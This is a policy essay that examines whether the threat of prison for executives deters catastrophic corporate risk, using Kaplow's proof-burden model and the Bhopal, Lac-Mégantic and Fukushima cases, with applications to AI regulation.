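Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, works out how strong the evidence should have to be. Requiring less of it deters more harmful acts, but it also frightens people away from useful ones, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of a lawsuit. At the best standard of proof, a small change makes these two effects equal:

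harmful acts deterred × (harm − offender's gain) = useful acts lost × benefit of each

Suppose a slightly lower standard would deter one more reckless AI release with a net expected harm of $25 billion, but would prevent some useful releases worth $1 billion each. Lowering the standard would be worthwhile if it prevented fewer than 25 useful releases.

The usual standards of proof depend only on how likely it is that the defendant is guilty. People often interpret proof beyond reasonable doubt as about 95 percent certainty, whether the crime is a theft or a catastrophe. Kaplow's model implies that courts should accept weaker evidence when the harm is greater and demand stronger evidence when people have many more opportunities to do useful things that look harmful.

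Applying Kaplow's reasoning to prison would mean convicting AI executives on weaker evidence than is required for thieves. Few people would accept that, because imprisoning an innocent person is unjust as well as harmful. American constitutional law also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for any crime. Legislators can still follow Kaplow's reasoning by letting a regulator halt a model on weaker evidence than a conviction requires, or by defining an offence that is easier to prove.

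They still have to weigh the benefits that caution would delay. In the running example, the precaution prevents $25 billion of expected harm, equivalent to about 1,825 deaths at $13.7 million each. Suppose the precaution is a delay, and the AI system would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year. A delay of less than about 67 days would prevent more deaths than it caused, but a year's delay would cause more than five times as many as it prevented.

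People who favor speed can add that the fear of prison would slow every system, including the harmless ones. If only one system in 20 carried the danger and nobody could tell which, the longest worthwhile delay would fall from 67 days to a little over three for each system. Developers can't charge for all the benefits of AI, so they already have too little reason to hurry for the public's sake. The benefits are also often easier to measure than the danger. If the precaution reduces the risk by only a tenth as much as its supporters think, the 67 days fall to less than a week.

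People who favor caution can reply that patients often have other sources of help. If a rival's system could save 9,000 of the 10,000 lives in the meantime, a delay of almost two years would be worthwhile. A delayed system can still bring most of its benefits later, whereas deaths in a catastrophe are permanent. The calculation also caps the harm at $5 trillion. If the harm were $16 trillion, the estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States, the longest worthwhile delay would be about seven months instead of 67 days.

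Both sides could agree on a narrow offence. The case for speed depends heavily on how many harmless systems the threat of prison would delay, and a criminal law that covered only the largest training runs would not apply to most of them. An executive could then avoid prison by getting a license, without having to guess what a jury would later consider reasonable. The remaining delay would depend mostly on how quickly the regulator reviewed applications.

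## Bhopal

Shortly after midnight on 3 December 1984, a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, began to leak methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly poisonous chemical. The wind carried the gas into crowded settlements beside the plant, and thousands of people died. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited (UCIL). Union Carbide Corporation, an American chemical company, owned 50.9 percent of UCIL, and Indian investors owned the rest. The case tests most of the argument for prison because the subsidiary could not pay for the harm, the parent was rich, and Indian prosecutors charged executives of both.

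### The leak and the decisions before it

MIC gives off heat when it reacts with water, and traces of metal can speed up the reaction until it runs out of control. Union Carbide's own guidance was to keep the liquid cold, fill tanks no more than halfway and have an empty tank ready for emergencies. The Supreme Court of India's *Keshub Mahindra vs. State of Madhya Pradesh* (1996) reproduces much of the charge sheet filed by the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigators. According to the charge sheet, staff had been unable to keep tank 610 under the required nitrogen pressure since 22 October, the refrigeration had been off for some time, the temperature gauge did not work, and the emergency tank already contained MIC.

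Government scientists concluded that about 500 kilograms of water had probably entered the tank while workers were flushing out pipes. Union Carbide has long maintained that a disgruntled worker put the water in deliberately. But the scientists found that the size of the leak depended on how much MIC was in one container, not on how much water got in. The tank held about 42 tonnes. The scientists calculated that if the plant had stored the same amount in 210 steel drums, no more than a fifth of a tonne would have escaped.

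Who chose the large tanks is still in dispute. Judge John Keenan of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York summarized the competing accounts in *In re Union Carbide* (1986), a ruling on whether American courts should hear the victims' claims. Edward Munoz, a former head of UCIL, swore that the parent company had insisted on bulk storage despite his warning that it was unsafe. Ranjit Dutta, another former UCIL manager, swore that this was untrue. Keenan left the question for a trial, which never took place.

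The two sides also disagreed about the plant's design. Union Carbide said it had supplied only a basic plan, and that UCIL and an engineering firm in Bombay had worked out the details. The CBI said the parent controlled everything important, and that defects in its design would have caused the disaster even if the staff had made no mistakes.

The parent knew about some of the dangers. A gas leak killed a worker at the plant in December 1981, and another put at least 25 people in hospital in February 1982. That May, three of the parent's American employees inspected the plant and reported a serious potential for large releases of toxic material. They also questioned whether the safety valve on one MIC tank could handle a runaway reaction. Union Carbide said UCIL's managers alone were responsible for acting on the report. Prosecutors later claimed nobody had fixed the problems.

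The plant lost about 50 million rupees (roughly $4 million) in the first ten months of 1984. On 26 October, the parent's regional office in Hong Kong told UCIL to close the plant and sell it. Prosecutors argued that managers had lost interest in the safety of a plant they were about to dismantle. That is plausible but unproven, and the managers' lawyer denied any settled plan to move the plant. An owner who expects to close a plant has little reason to pay for new equipment, but using up or destroying the stored MIC would have been consistent with closing it.

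### How many people the gas harmed

Nobody knows exactly how many people died. *Bhopal in the Federal Courts* (Krishnan, 2020) gives estimates of about 5,200, 15,000 and 25,000. The official figures began well below this range and have gradually risen to its lower end. The latest come from the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. Versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), which lists compensation cases up to October 2022.

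| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Highest estimate known to the New York court, 1986 | 2,100 |
| Indian government, as recorded in 1988 | 2,660 |
| Supreme Court of India's assumption for the settlement, 1989 | About 3,000 |
| Indian criminal charges, 1993 | 3,828 |
| Compensation cases for deaths, October 2022 | 5,479 |

The same compensation records list 5,125 people with permanent disabilities, 34,343 with temporary ones and 527,727 with minor injuries. The last figure is a poor guide to how many people became ill, because the government also paid people for having been in the affected areas that night. But records based on claims can miss people who died without relatives to claim for them.

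### Where the victims could sue

The Indian government passed a law that let it sue on behalf of all the victims, and it took the case to the United States. The Christian Science Monitor's *Untangling the legal mess left by Bhopal* reported that the government hoped to win a larger settlement there. In May 1986, Keenan refused to hear the case because most of the witnesses and documents were in India. The victims' lawyers had argued that an American trial would do more to deter American companies, but Keenan thought the United States had only a slight interest in the case. According to Krishnan, Keenan issued another 16 rulings on Bhopal cases by 2014, and the victims ultimately won none of them.

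India then sued Union Carbide in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. It could not have collected that much in India, because UCIL's assets there were worth only about 1 billion rupees, or $63 million at the exchange rate used for the later settlement. India would have had to ask American courts to enforce any larger judgment. An American appeals court had ruled that Union Carbide could resist enforcement if the Indian courts denied it due process, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1987). The Supreme Court of India feared that American judges might object to India's rule of absolute liability, harsher than the strict liability they were used to.

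In February 1989, while the victims were still waiting for money, the two sides settled for $470 million, or about $820 for each of the 573,485 cases on record in 2022. The court had allowed an average of 233,000 rupees (about $14,600) for each death.

Victims eventually received more than those figures suggest. Interest and a rise in the dollar increased the fund, and the authorities paid out over 30 billion rupees, an average of about 53,000 rupees per case. An Indian official calculated that this was nearly six times what victims of road accidents received. But the gains from interest and exchange rates cost Union Carbide nothing, so they did not add to deterrence. According to the company's annual report for 1988, resolving the litigation cost 43 cents a share, in a year when it earned $4.88 a share.

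The government asked for more compensation in 2010, because there had been more victims than the court assumed in 1989. DW put the extra claim at 78.4 billion rupees, or about $950 million. The Supreme Court of India rejected it in March 2023. The judges said that a settlement was either valid or void, and that they could not add to it decades later. They also blamed the government for a shortfall, because it had never bought the medical insurance that the court ordered in 1991 for at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later.

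### Could the parent have paid?

UCIL could not have paid for the disaster. Its Indian assets would have covered about an eighth of the settlement and 2 percent of India's original claim. At the end of 1984, its parent's accounts showed assets of about $10.5 billion and shareholders' equity (assets minus debts) of about $4.9 billion. Press reports put the parent's liability insurance at around $200 million. The parent could therefore have paid the full $3.3 billion that India originally claimed, though probably only by selling large parts of its business.

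Whether Union Carbide could have paid for the whole harm depends on the value placed on a life. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million, or about $4.5 million in 1984 prices. At that rate, the 5,479 deaths come to about $25 billion, more than twice everything the company owned. But economists often scale such figures to local incomes, and the average American then earned roughly 60 times as much as the average Indian. Using a value one-sixtieth as large reduces the total for the deaths to about $400 million, not counting injuries.

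Many people would object to valuing Indian lives at the lower figure, which also gives companies a reason to put their most dangerous plants in poor countries. If the American figure is used, Bhopal supports the first premise of the argument for prison, that a harm can exceed everything the firm owns. But Union Carbide paid less than a tenth of its equity, so it still had money to pay more.

The parent company's wealth shrank while the case went on. In the winter of 1985–86, Union Carbide fought off a takeover by borrowing heavily to buy back more than half of its own shares. It then sold its consumer brands, including Eveready batteries, and paid much of the proceeds to shareholders. The takeover bid can explain these steps without assuming a plan to cheat the victims, but they had much the same effect as the taxi owners' borrowing in New York. India asked the court in Bhopal to stop the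 company from disposing of assets, and Union Carbide promised to keep $3 billion available. The $3 billion nearly covered India's claim, which is good evidence that a court can stop a large company from disposing of its assets if it acts early.

Investors also sued, saying Union Carbide had not told them about the plant's dangers. Keenan rejected their suits and said they should have known, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Union Carbide stockholders' suits rejected*. If the investors did not know, the share price could not have put the pressure on managers that Hansmann and Kraakman expected.

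### The people charged

Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, flew to India after the leak. Police arrested him in Bhopal on 7 December 1984, together with Keshub Mahindra, UCIL's chairman, and Vijay Gokhale, its managing director. They released Anderson on bail the same day. PTI's *Police released Anderson after 'deleting' serious charges* (2010) reported, citing court documents, that officers had first removed a more serious charge from the complaint. Anderson returned to the United States and never appeared before an Indian court.

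The 1989 settlement ended the criminal cases as well as the civil ones, so Union Carbide's money in effect freed its executives from the threat of prison. Victims' groups objected, and in 1991 the Supreme Court restored the prosecutions but left the financial terms unchanged. Any system that relies on both financial penalties and prison has a serious weakness if a company can pay more to keep its executives free, because the shareholders then bear the penalty meant for the executives.

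In 1993 a judge in Bhopal charged the Indian defendants with culpable homicide, which carried up to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court of India threw out that charge in 1996. Prosecutors had to show that the defendants knew running the plant that night was likely to kill people, and the court found no evidence of this, even if the plant was defective. The court left them facing a charge of causing death by negligence, which carried a maximum of two years.

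The ruling exposes a gap in the law that goes well beyond Bhopal. Someone who takes a 1 percent risk of killing thousands of people doesn't know that death is likely, so a crime that requires this knowledge excludes most reckless decisions about rare catastrophes, however large the expected harm. An offence of knowingly running a plant without its required safety systems would have fitted the evidence much better.

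Anderson's case had become separate from the others, so the ten-year charge still stood against him. According to Rediff (2010), the CBI tried to reduce the charge to the two-year offence in 2002, but a magistrate refused and told the agency to explain what it was doing about extradition. India formally requested his extradition in 2003, and the United States refused in 2004. Anderson died in Florida in 2014, aged 92.

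The Indian managers' trial ended in June 2010, after the prosecution had called 178 witnesses. DNA's *Synergy of worst of American and Indian cultures to blame for Bhopal* reported that the magistrate sentenced Mahindra and six others to two years each, and that all seven got bail shortly afterwards. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a two-year sentence that begins more than 25 years after the crime deters about as much as two months served immediately, and less if the offender doesn't expect to serve it.

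The managers argued in their defence that the parent had designed the plant and had far more experience with MIC, according to the judgment in *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others* (Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate Bhopal, 2010). But in New York, the parent had argued that Indians had worked out the design and ran the plant themselves. No court heard both sides in one trial and decided between them. The third premise, that someone who can go to prison controls the risk, may well have been true at Bhopal, but the courts never established who that person was.

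The sentences didn't reflect differences in control either. Mahindra was a non-executive chairman based in Bombay, while another convicted man was a plant operator. A lawyers' commentary published by Mondaq, *Comment on the decision of the Chief Judicial Magistrate, Bhopal*, criticized the magistrate for finding everyone from the operator to the chairman equally guilty. Punishing an operator as heavily as a chairman does little to make chairmen careful, and it gives some support to the worry that the wrong people will be imprisoned.

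After the public outcry over the sentences, the CBI asked the Supreme Court of India to restore the ten-year charge. The petitions, described in *C.b.i. & Others v. Keshub Mahindra* (2011), failed in May 2011. The convicted men also appealed. Mahindra died in 2023, apparently without a final ruling on his appeal.

The case against Union Carbide itself is still open, but with Anderson dead, a conviction could lead only to a fine. Dow Chemical bought the company in 2001, and a Bhopal court has been trying since 2005 to make Dow explain why it should not produce its subsidiary for trial. Dow first appeared in October 2023, after seven summonses, and only to argue that the court had no jurisdiction over it. IANS's *BGIA challenges Dow Chemical's jurisdiction plea in Bhopal gas tragedy case* (2026) reported that a survivors' group answered that argument on 4 December and that the next hearing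 is on 20 January 2027.

### What a real threat of prison might have changed

UCIL had too little money for the victims to rely on, but a shortage of money does not explain why its parent paid so little. The corporate structure let the parent own half of a dangerous business while arguing that it was not responsible for the business's safety. Weak enforcement contributed at least as much. Indian courts were slow, American courts would not hear the case, and neither government brought Anderson to trial. If American courts had held the parent fully liable from the start, the victims could have pursued assets many times larger than UCIL's. Bhopal is therefore weak support for the second premise, that no one can readily enlarge the pool of money at risk.

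Suppose, for illustration, that storing the MIC in drums would have cut the annual chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. This precaution would have been worth $470,000 a year to the parent's shareholders if the parent expected a disaster to cost it $470 million, and $3.3 million a year if it expected to pay India's whole claim of $3.3 billion.

Now suppose the parent still expected to pay only $470 million, but an executive with 0.1 percent of its shares also faced ten years in prison. If the executive considered the sentence as bad as losing $5 million, and a court would impose it after half of all such disasters, the precaution's reduction in the risk of prison would be worth $2,500 a year to the executive. Since the executive would bear only a thousandth of the precaution's cost, that would justify spending another $2.5 million of the company's money, or about $3 million in all.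 In this example, a credible threat of prison would have worked nearly as well as full payment. Anderson actually faced almost no chance of conviction, which would have justified almost no extra spending.

The threat of prison would have been most likely to change decisions that cost little and that one person at the parent company could make alone. An executive who feared prison might have demanded proof that UCIL had fixed the problems found in 1982, or ordered the plant to get rid of its MIC before closing. The threat would probably have had less effect on the original design, which many engineers in two countries had settled years earlier.

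The same fear could also have led the parent company to avoid learning about the dangers. The 1982 inspection became evidence against Union Carbide because its own employees had found the dangers. An executive who could go to prison for knowing about a hazard might have sent no inspectors, or sold the plant quickly to a buyer with less money and less expertise. To prevent this, the law would have to require parent companies to inspect their most dangerous subsidiaries, and it would have to punish executives who failed to arrange the inspections.

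The law would also have to be American. Anderson was safe in the United States because India could not bring him to trial without American help, and a longer Indian sentence would not have changed that. An AI system built in California could do most of its damage in India, and Indian prosecutors would then depend on the same kind of extradition request. An American offence that covered harm abroad would let American prosecutors charge the executives where they live.

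## Fukushima and Lac-Mégantic

The most senior defendant in the Bhopal case never came to trial, but prosecutors did bring individuals to court after two later disasters. In 2011, a tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and in 2013 an oil train destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, a small town in Quebec. Each disaster cost far more than the company responsible could pay, and no court convicted anyone of causing the deaths.

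### The oil train

On the night of 5 July 2013, Thomas Harding, the only crew member, parked a train carrying 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic. He set seven hand brakes and left a locomotive running to keep the air brakes on. The locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure. Soon after 1 a.m. the train rolled into town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Canada's Transportation Safety Board later concluded that the train had needed at least 17 hand brakes.

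The Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway had about C$25 million of liability insurance when its train derailed in Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. It sought bankruptcy protection a month later, and a buyer paid about US$16 million for it. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of US$13.7 million per death, the deaths alone come to about US$644 million.

Most of the compensation therefore came from other companies. By June 2015, 24 of the 25 defendants in the wrongful death suits had joined a settlement fund of US$345 million (C$431 million), according to the Bangor Daily News (2015). World Fuel Services, which owned the oil, contributed US$110 million after the railway's bankruptcy trustee sued it for understating how dangerous the oil was. Irving Oil paid US$60 million, according to Fox Business' *Proposed fund for victims of fiery train derailment that killed 47*. Insurance Journal's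 *Lac Megantic Train Crash Victims’ Fund to Begin Payments without CP Rail* (2015) also lists General Electric, Shell, ConocoPhillips and Marathon Oil as contributors. The railway's entire insurance policy would have covered about 6 percent of the fund.

Canadian Pacific, a much larger railway that had carried the oil for part of its journey, refused to contribute. Quebec sued it for C$409 million, but a judge ruled in 2022 that it was not responsible.

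Families of the dead were to receive just under $58 million of the first US$200 million, or about $1.2 million per death, according to an earlier Bangor Daily News (2015) article. Canadian governments were to receive $86 million. The federal government had also promised up to C$95 million for decontamination, according to Transport Canada's *Support for the people of Lac-Mégantic*.

The fund did much more for victims than for deterrence. Shell's money could compensate a family, but it didn't increase the losses of the railway's owners. Bunker Index (2015) reported that World Fuel expected its insurers to cover its whole contribution. Oil companies that expect such bills may choose safer railways, but the owners of a small railway still risk little more than the railway itself.

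Suppose, for illustration, that adding a second crew member to each oil train would have cost $300,000 a year and cut the annual chance of such a disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Because the railway was worth only $16 million, this would have reduced its owners' expected loss by $32,000 a year. Counting only the settlement fund, it would have reduced the expected harm by $690,000 a year.

### Why the operating staff stood trial

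Prosecutors charged Harding, the traffic controller Richard Labrie and the operations manager Jean Demaître with criminal negligence causing death, which carries up to life in prison. A jury acquitted all three in January 2018. Prosecutors had also charged the bankrupt railway but dropped that case a few months later.

Prosecutors never charged the railway's chairman, Edward Burkhardt, with criminal negligence, probably because the evidence against Harding was more clear-cut. Harding had broken a specific rule that night, and investigators could count the handbrakes he had set. The railway's decision to run trains with one-person crews was probably more important, but it was legal because the federal regulator had allowed it. The Transportation Safety Board listed 18 causes and contributing factors, including poor training, a badly repaired engine and weak government oversight. Prosecutors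 would have struggled to meet the Canadian test for criminal negligence, which requires proof that an individual executive's part in this was a marked and substantial departure from reasonable conduct.

In February 2018, the railway's former president and several other managers pleaded guilty to a lesser offence under the Railway Safety Act over the failure to test the brakes properly. Each received a C$50,000 fine. Prosecutors could prove this offence without showing that a manager had caused 47 deaths. A fine that small would hardly change a railway's safety budget, but a legislature could attach a short prison term to the same offence.

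### The bill for Fukushima

Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for an accident, with no limit on the amount. A year before the tsunami, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns Fukushima Daiichi, had assets of about 13 trillion yen and equity of about 2.5 trillion.

By March 2026 TEPCO had paid 11.7 trillion yen in compensation and expected the total to reach 13.8 trillion, according to a Board of Audit review reported by Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Decommissioning will cost at least another 5.8 trillion. The combined bill of 19.6 trillion yen is nearly eight times the company's equity before the accident.

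The state kept TEPCO in business by advancing it 11.5 trillion yen through a special public body. Auditors calculated that the government will recover its money in 2050 if everything goes to plan, or in 2065 if TEPCO's share price and special payments stay at recent levels. TEPCO lost 454 billion yen in the year to March 2026, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026). TEPCO (2026) announced further state assistance on 25 November.

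Other nuclear operators help to repay the state. The industry contributes 194.6 billion yen a year, of which TEPCO pays 67.5 billion. This arrangement resembles the proposal to make AI developers cover one another's unpaid damages, but Japan introduced it after the accident, so it gave rival utilities no reason to check TEPCO's sea defences beforehand.

The rescue also kept shareholders from losing everything. TEPCO's shares traded above 2,000 yen just before the disaster and averaged about 615 yen in the year to March 2026. Even when a company's liability is legally unlimited, its shareholders can be left with something if the government can't let the company fail.

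### Whether the tsunami was foreseeable

In 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that a major tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along a long stretch of Japan's Pacific coast. It put the chance at about 6 percent over 30 years for any one section, such as the waters off Fukushima. In 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary used that forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres high.

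TEPCO's engineers presented the figure in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. They explained that keeping the water out might take a wall about 10 metres high. Muto asked for more studies, then decided to have an engineering society examine the forecast before TEPCO built anything. At a meeting of senior management in February 2009, a manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, and nobody asked why.

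Prosecutors declined to charge TEPCO's leaders, but a citizens' panel overruled them. In February 2016, court-appointed lawyers charged Muto, fellow vice president Ichiro Takekuro and former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata with professional negligence, The Japan Times (2025) reported. The charges covered 44 deaths, mostly of patients who died after long and chaotic evacuations, and carried at most five years in prison. The law professor Masahide Maeda (2023) called the case borderline.

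Two lower courts acquitted all three, and Katsumata died in October 2024. In March 2025, Japan's Supreme Court (2025) upheld the other two acquittals. It accepted that the 2002 forecast did not show a realistic possibility of a tsunami higher than the ground the plant stood on. The forecast offered little positive evidence that such earthquakes could happen off Fukushima, the body that issued it had rated its confidence in it as fairly low, and other public authorities had not fully adopted it. Maeda (2025) considered the result natural under existing Japanese case law on negligence.

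A civil court had reached the opposite conclusion in July 2022, when the Tokyo District Court held four former executives liable to TEPCO in a shareholder suit. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges said the four "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety". The court found that they could have recognized the danger and should have promptly ordered protective work, which would very probably have prevented the accident.

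The Tokyo High Court (2025) reversed that decision in June, largely because it considered a different precaution, shutting the plant down. The judges doubted that TEPCO could have finished its defences before March 2011. They reasoned that if executives had known a large tsunami might come at any time, they could not have let the reactors run during construction. The warning therefore had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown, and the judges found that it was not. In a 2008 survey, earthquake specialists had given the theory behind the 15.7-metre calculation an average weight of only about 39 percent. Even the engineers who wanted to build defences had felt no urgency. They expected a reviewer at the regulator to insist on the forecast.

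Judging by the High Court's figures, a shutdown would probably have been too expensive. Daiichi and the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, which would also have had to close, supplied about 23 percent of the electricity used in TEPCO's area. Replacing that power with fossil fuels would have added at least 400 billion yen a year to fuel costs. With an accident costing 19.6 trillion yen, a shutdown would have been worthwhile only if the annual risk of an accident was about 2 percent or more. The 2002 forecast implied an earthquake risk of about 0.2 percent a year, and not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant.

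Cheaper precautions look much better. At a risk of 0.2 percent a year, complete protection would have been worth 39 billion yen annually. A study that TEPCO received just after the accident put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at slightly less than 1 in 10,000 a year. Even at that rate, protection would have been worth nearly 2 billion yen a year, which could have paid for watertight doors or backup generators on higher ground.

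The High Court rejected waterproofing as a solution because engineers at the time relied mainly on keeping water off the site. But in December 2008 another operator, Japan Atomic Power, began work on sea defences, including waterproof doors, at its Tokai No. 2 plant, and finished within a year. The judges considered Tokai's waterproofing inadequate, so similar work may not have prevented the Fukushima accident. Still, the work at Tokai suggests that a company could act on an uncertain warning without closing its plant.

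### The report that TEPCO did not send

One Supreme Court judge, Koichi Kusano, agreed with the acquittals but suggested that prosecutors might have chosen a different charge. TEPCO gave its regulator the 15.7-metre calculation on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami and almost three years after receiving it. Kusano argued that the company had a duty to report it promptly, and that the regulator could then have ordered protective work. Every reactor had to stop for inspection at least once every 13 months, so each would have stayed off until it complied with the order. Kusano admitted that it was uncertain whether the regulator would have issued one.

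A charge of failing to report would have been easier to prove in one respect, because prosecutors would not have had to show that executives expected a disaster, only that they had received important safety information and kept it from the regulator. To convict them of causing the deaths, though, prosecutors would still have had to prove what the regulator would have done with the information. A separate offence of withholding it would avoid that problem. An AI law could similarly require executives to report dangerous test results within days, with prison for those who deliberately fail to do so.

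### Thirteen trillion yen from four people

The 2022 judgment ordered Katsumata, Muto, Takekuro and the former president Masataka Shimizu to pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion at the time, as Fortune (2022) reported. Each was liable for the whole amount. The award included 7.1 trillion yen for compensation to victims, 4.6 trillion for decontamination and 1.6 trillion for decommissioning.

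If each of the four executives had owned 1 billion yen, together they could have paid 0.03 percent of the 13.32 trillion yen award. At the 5 percent interest that the shareholders had requested, the debt would have grown by 1.8 billion yen a day. An award of 10 billion yen would have ruined the executives just as completely, so the other 13.31 trillion added nothing to the threat. When Katsumata died, most of his close family renounced the inheritance, and one child accepted liability only up to the value of the estate. Personal liability for damages, like corporate liability, is therefore limited by what the defendant can pay, and individuals reach that limit much sooner than companies do.

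The deterrent effect of prison is also limited. Suppose an executive with 1 billion yen considered a five-year sentence as bad as losing another billion, and faced a 0.2 percent annual risk of a disaster followed by certain punishment. The executive's expected loss from bankruptcy and prison together would be 4 million yen a year, about $29,000 at the 2022 exchange rate. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of a shutdown, but it might be enough to make an executive spend the company's money on watertight doors.

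### Control and proof

Both disasters support the first premise of the argument for prison, that the harm a firm causes can exceed the value of everything it owns. The two companies were very different in size, so the problem is not confined to small firms with little insurance.

The third premise, that someone who can go to prison controls the risk, raises opposite difficulties in the two cases. At Lac-Mégantic, prosecutors had clear evidence against people with little control over crew sizes or maintenance budgets. At Fukushima, they charged people who could order new defences, but had much weaker evidence that those people should have known what was coming, and nobody was punished. Another citizens' panel, Tokyo's First Committee for the Inquest of Prosecution (2016), agreed that prosecutors should not charge five less senior people at TEPCO and the regulator, noting that their authority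 was very different from the executives'. Japan therefore avoided punishing subordinates for their superiors' decisions.

The fourth premise requires prison to be both likely and severe enough to deter. The maximum sentence was life in Canada and five years in Japan, but the result was the same, so raising either maximum would not have helped unless courts became more likely to convict.

These cases and Bhopal provide very little evidence of how often the threat of prison works. If it prevented nine disasters out of ten, a collection of famous disasters would contain only the tenth, and the threat would appear to have failed every time. The acquittals also came years after the decisions that mattered. Muto could not have known in 2008 how a court would rule in 2025, and may never have thought about prison at all. None of the three countries had a record of imprisoning executives for such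 disasters, so these cases are not evidence of how executives behave when they expect a conviction. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar companies whose leaders faced different risks of prison, including companies where nothing went wrong.
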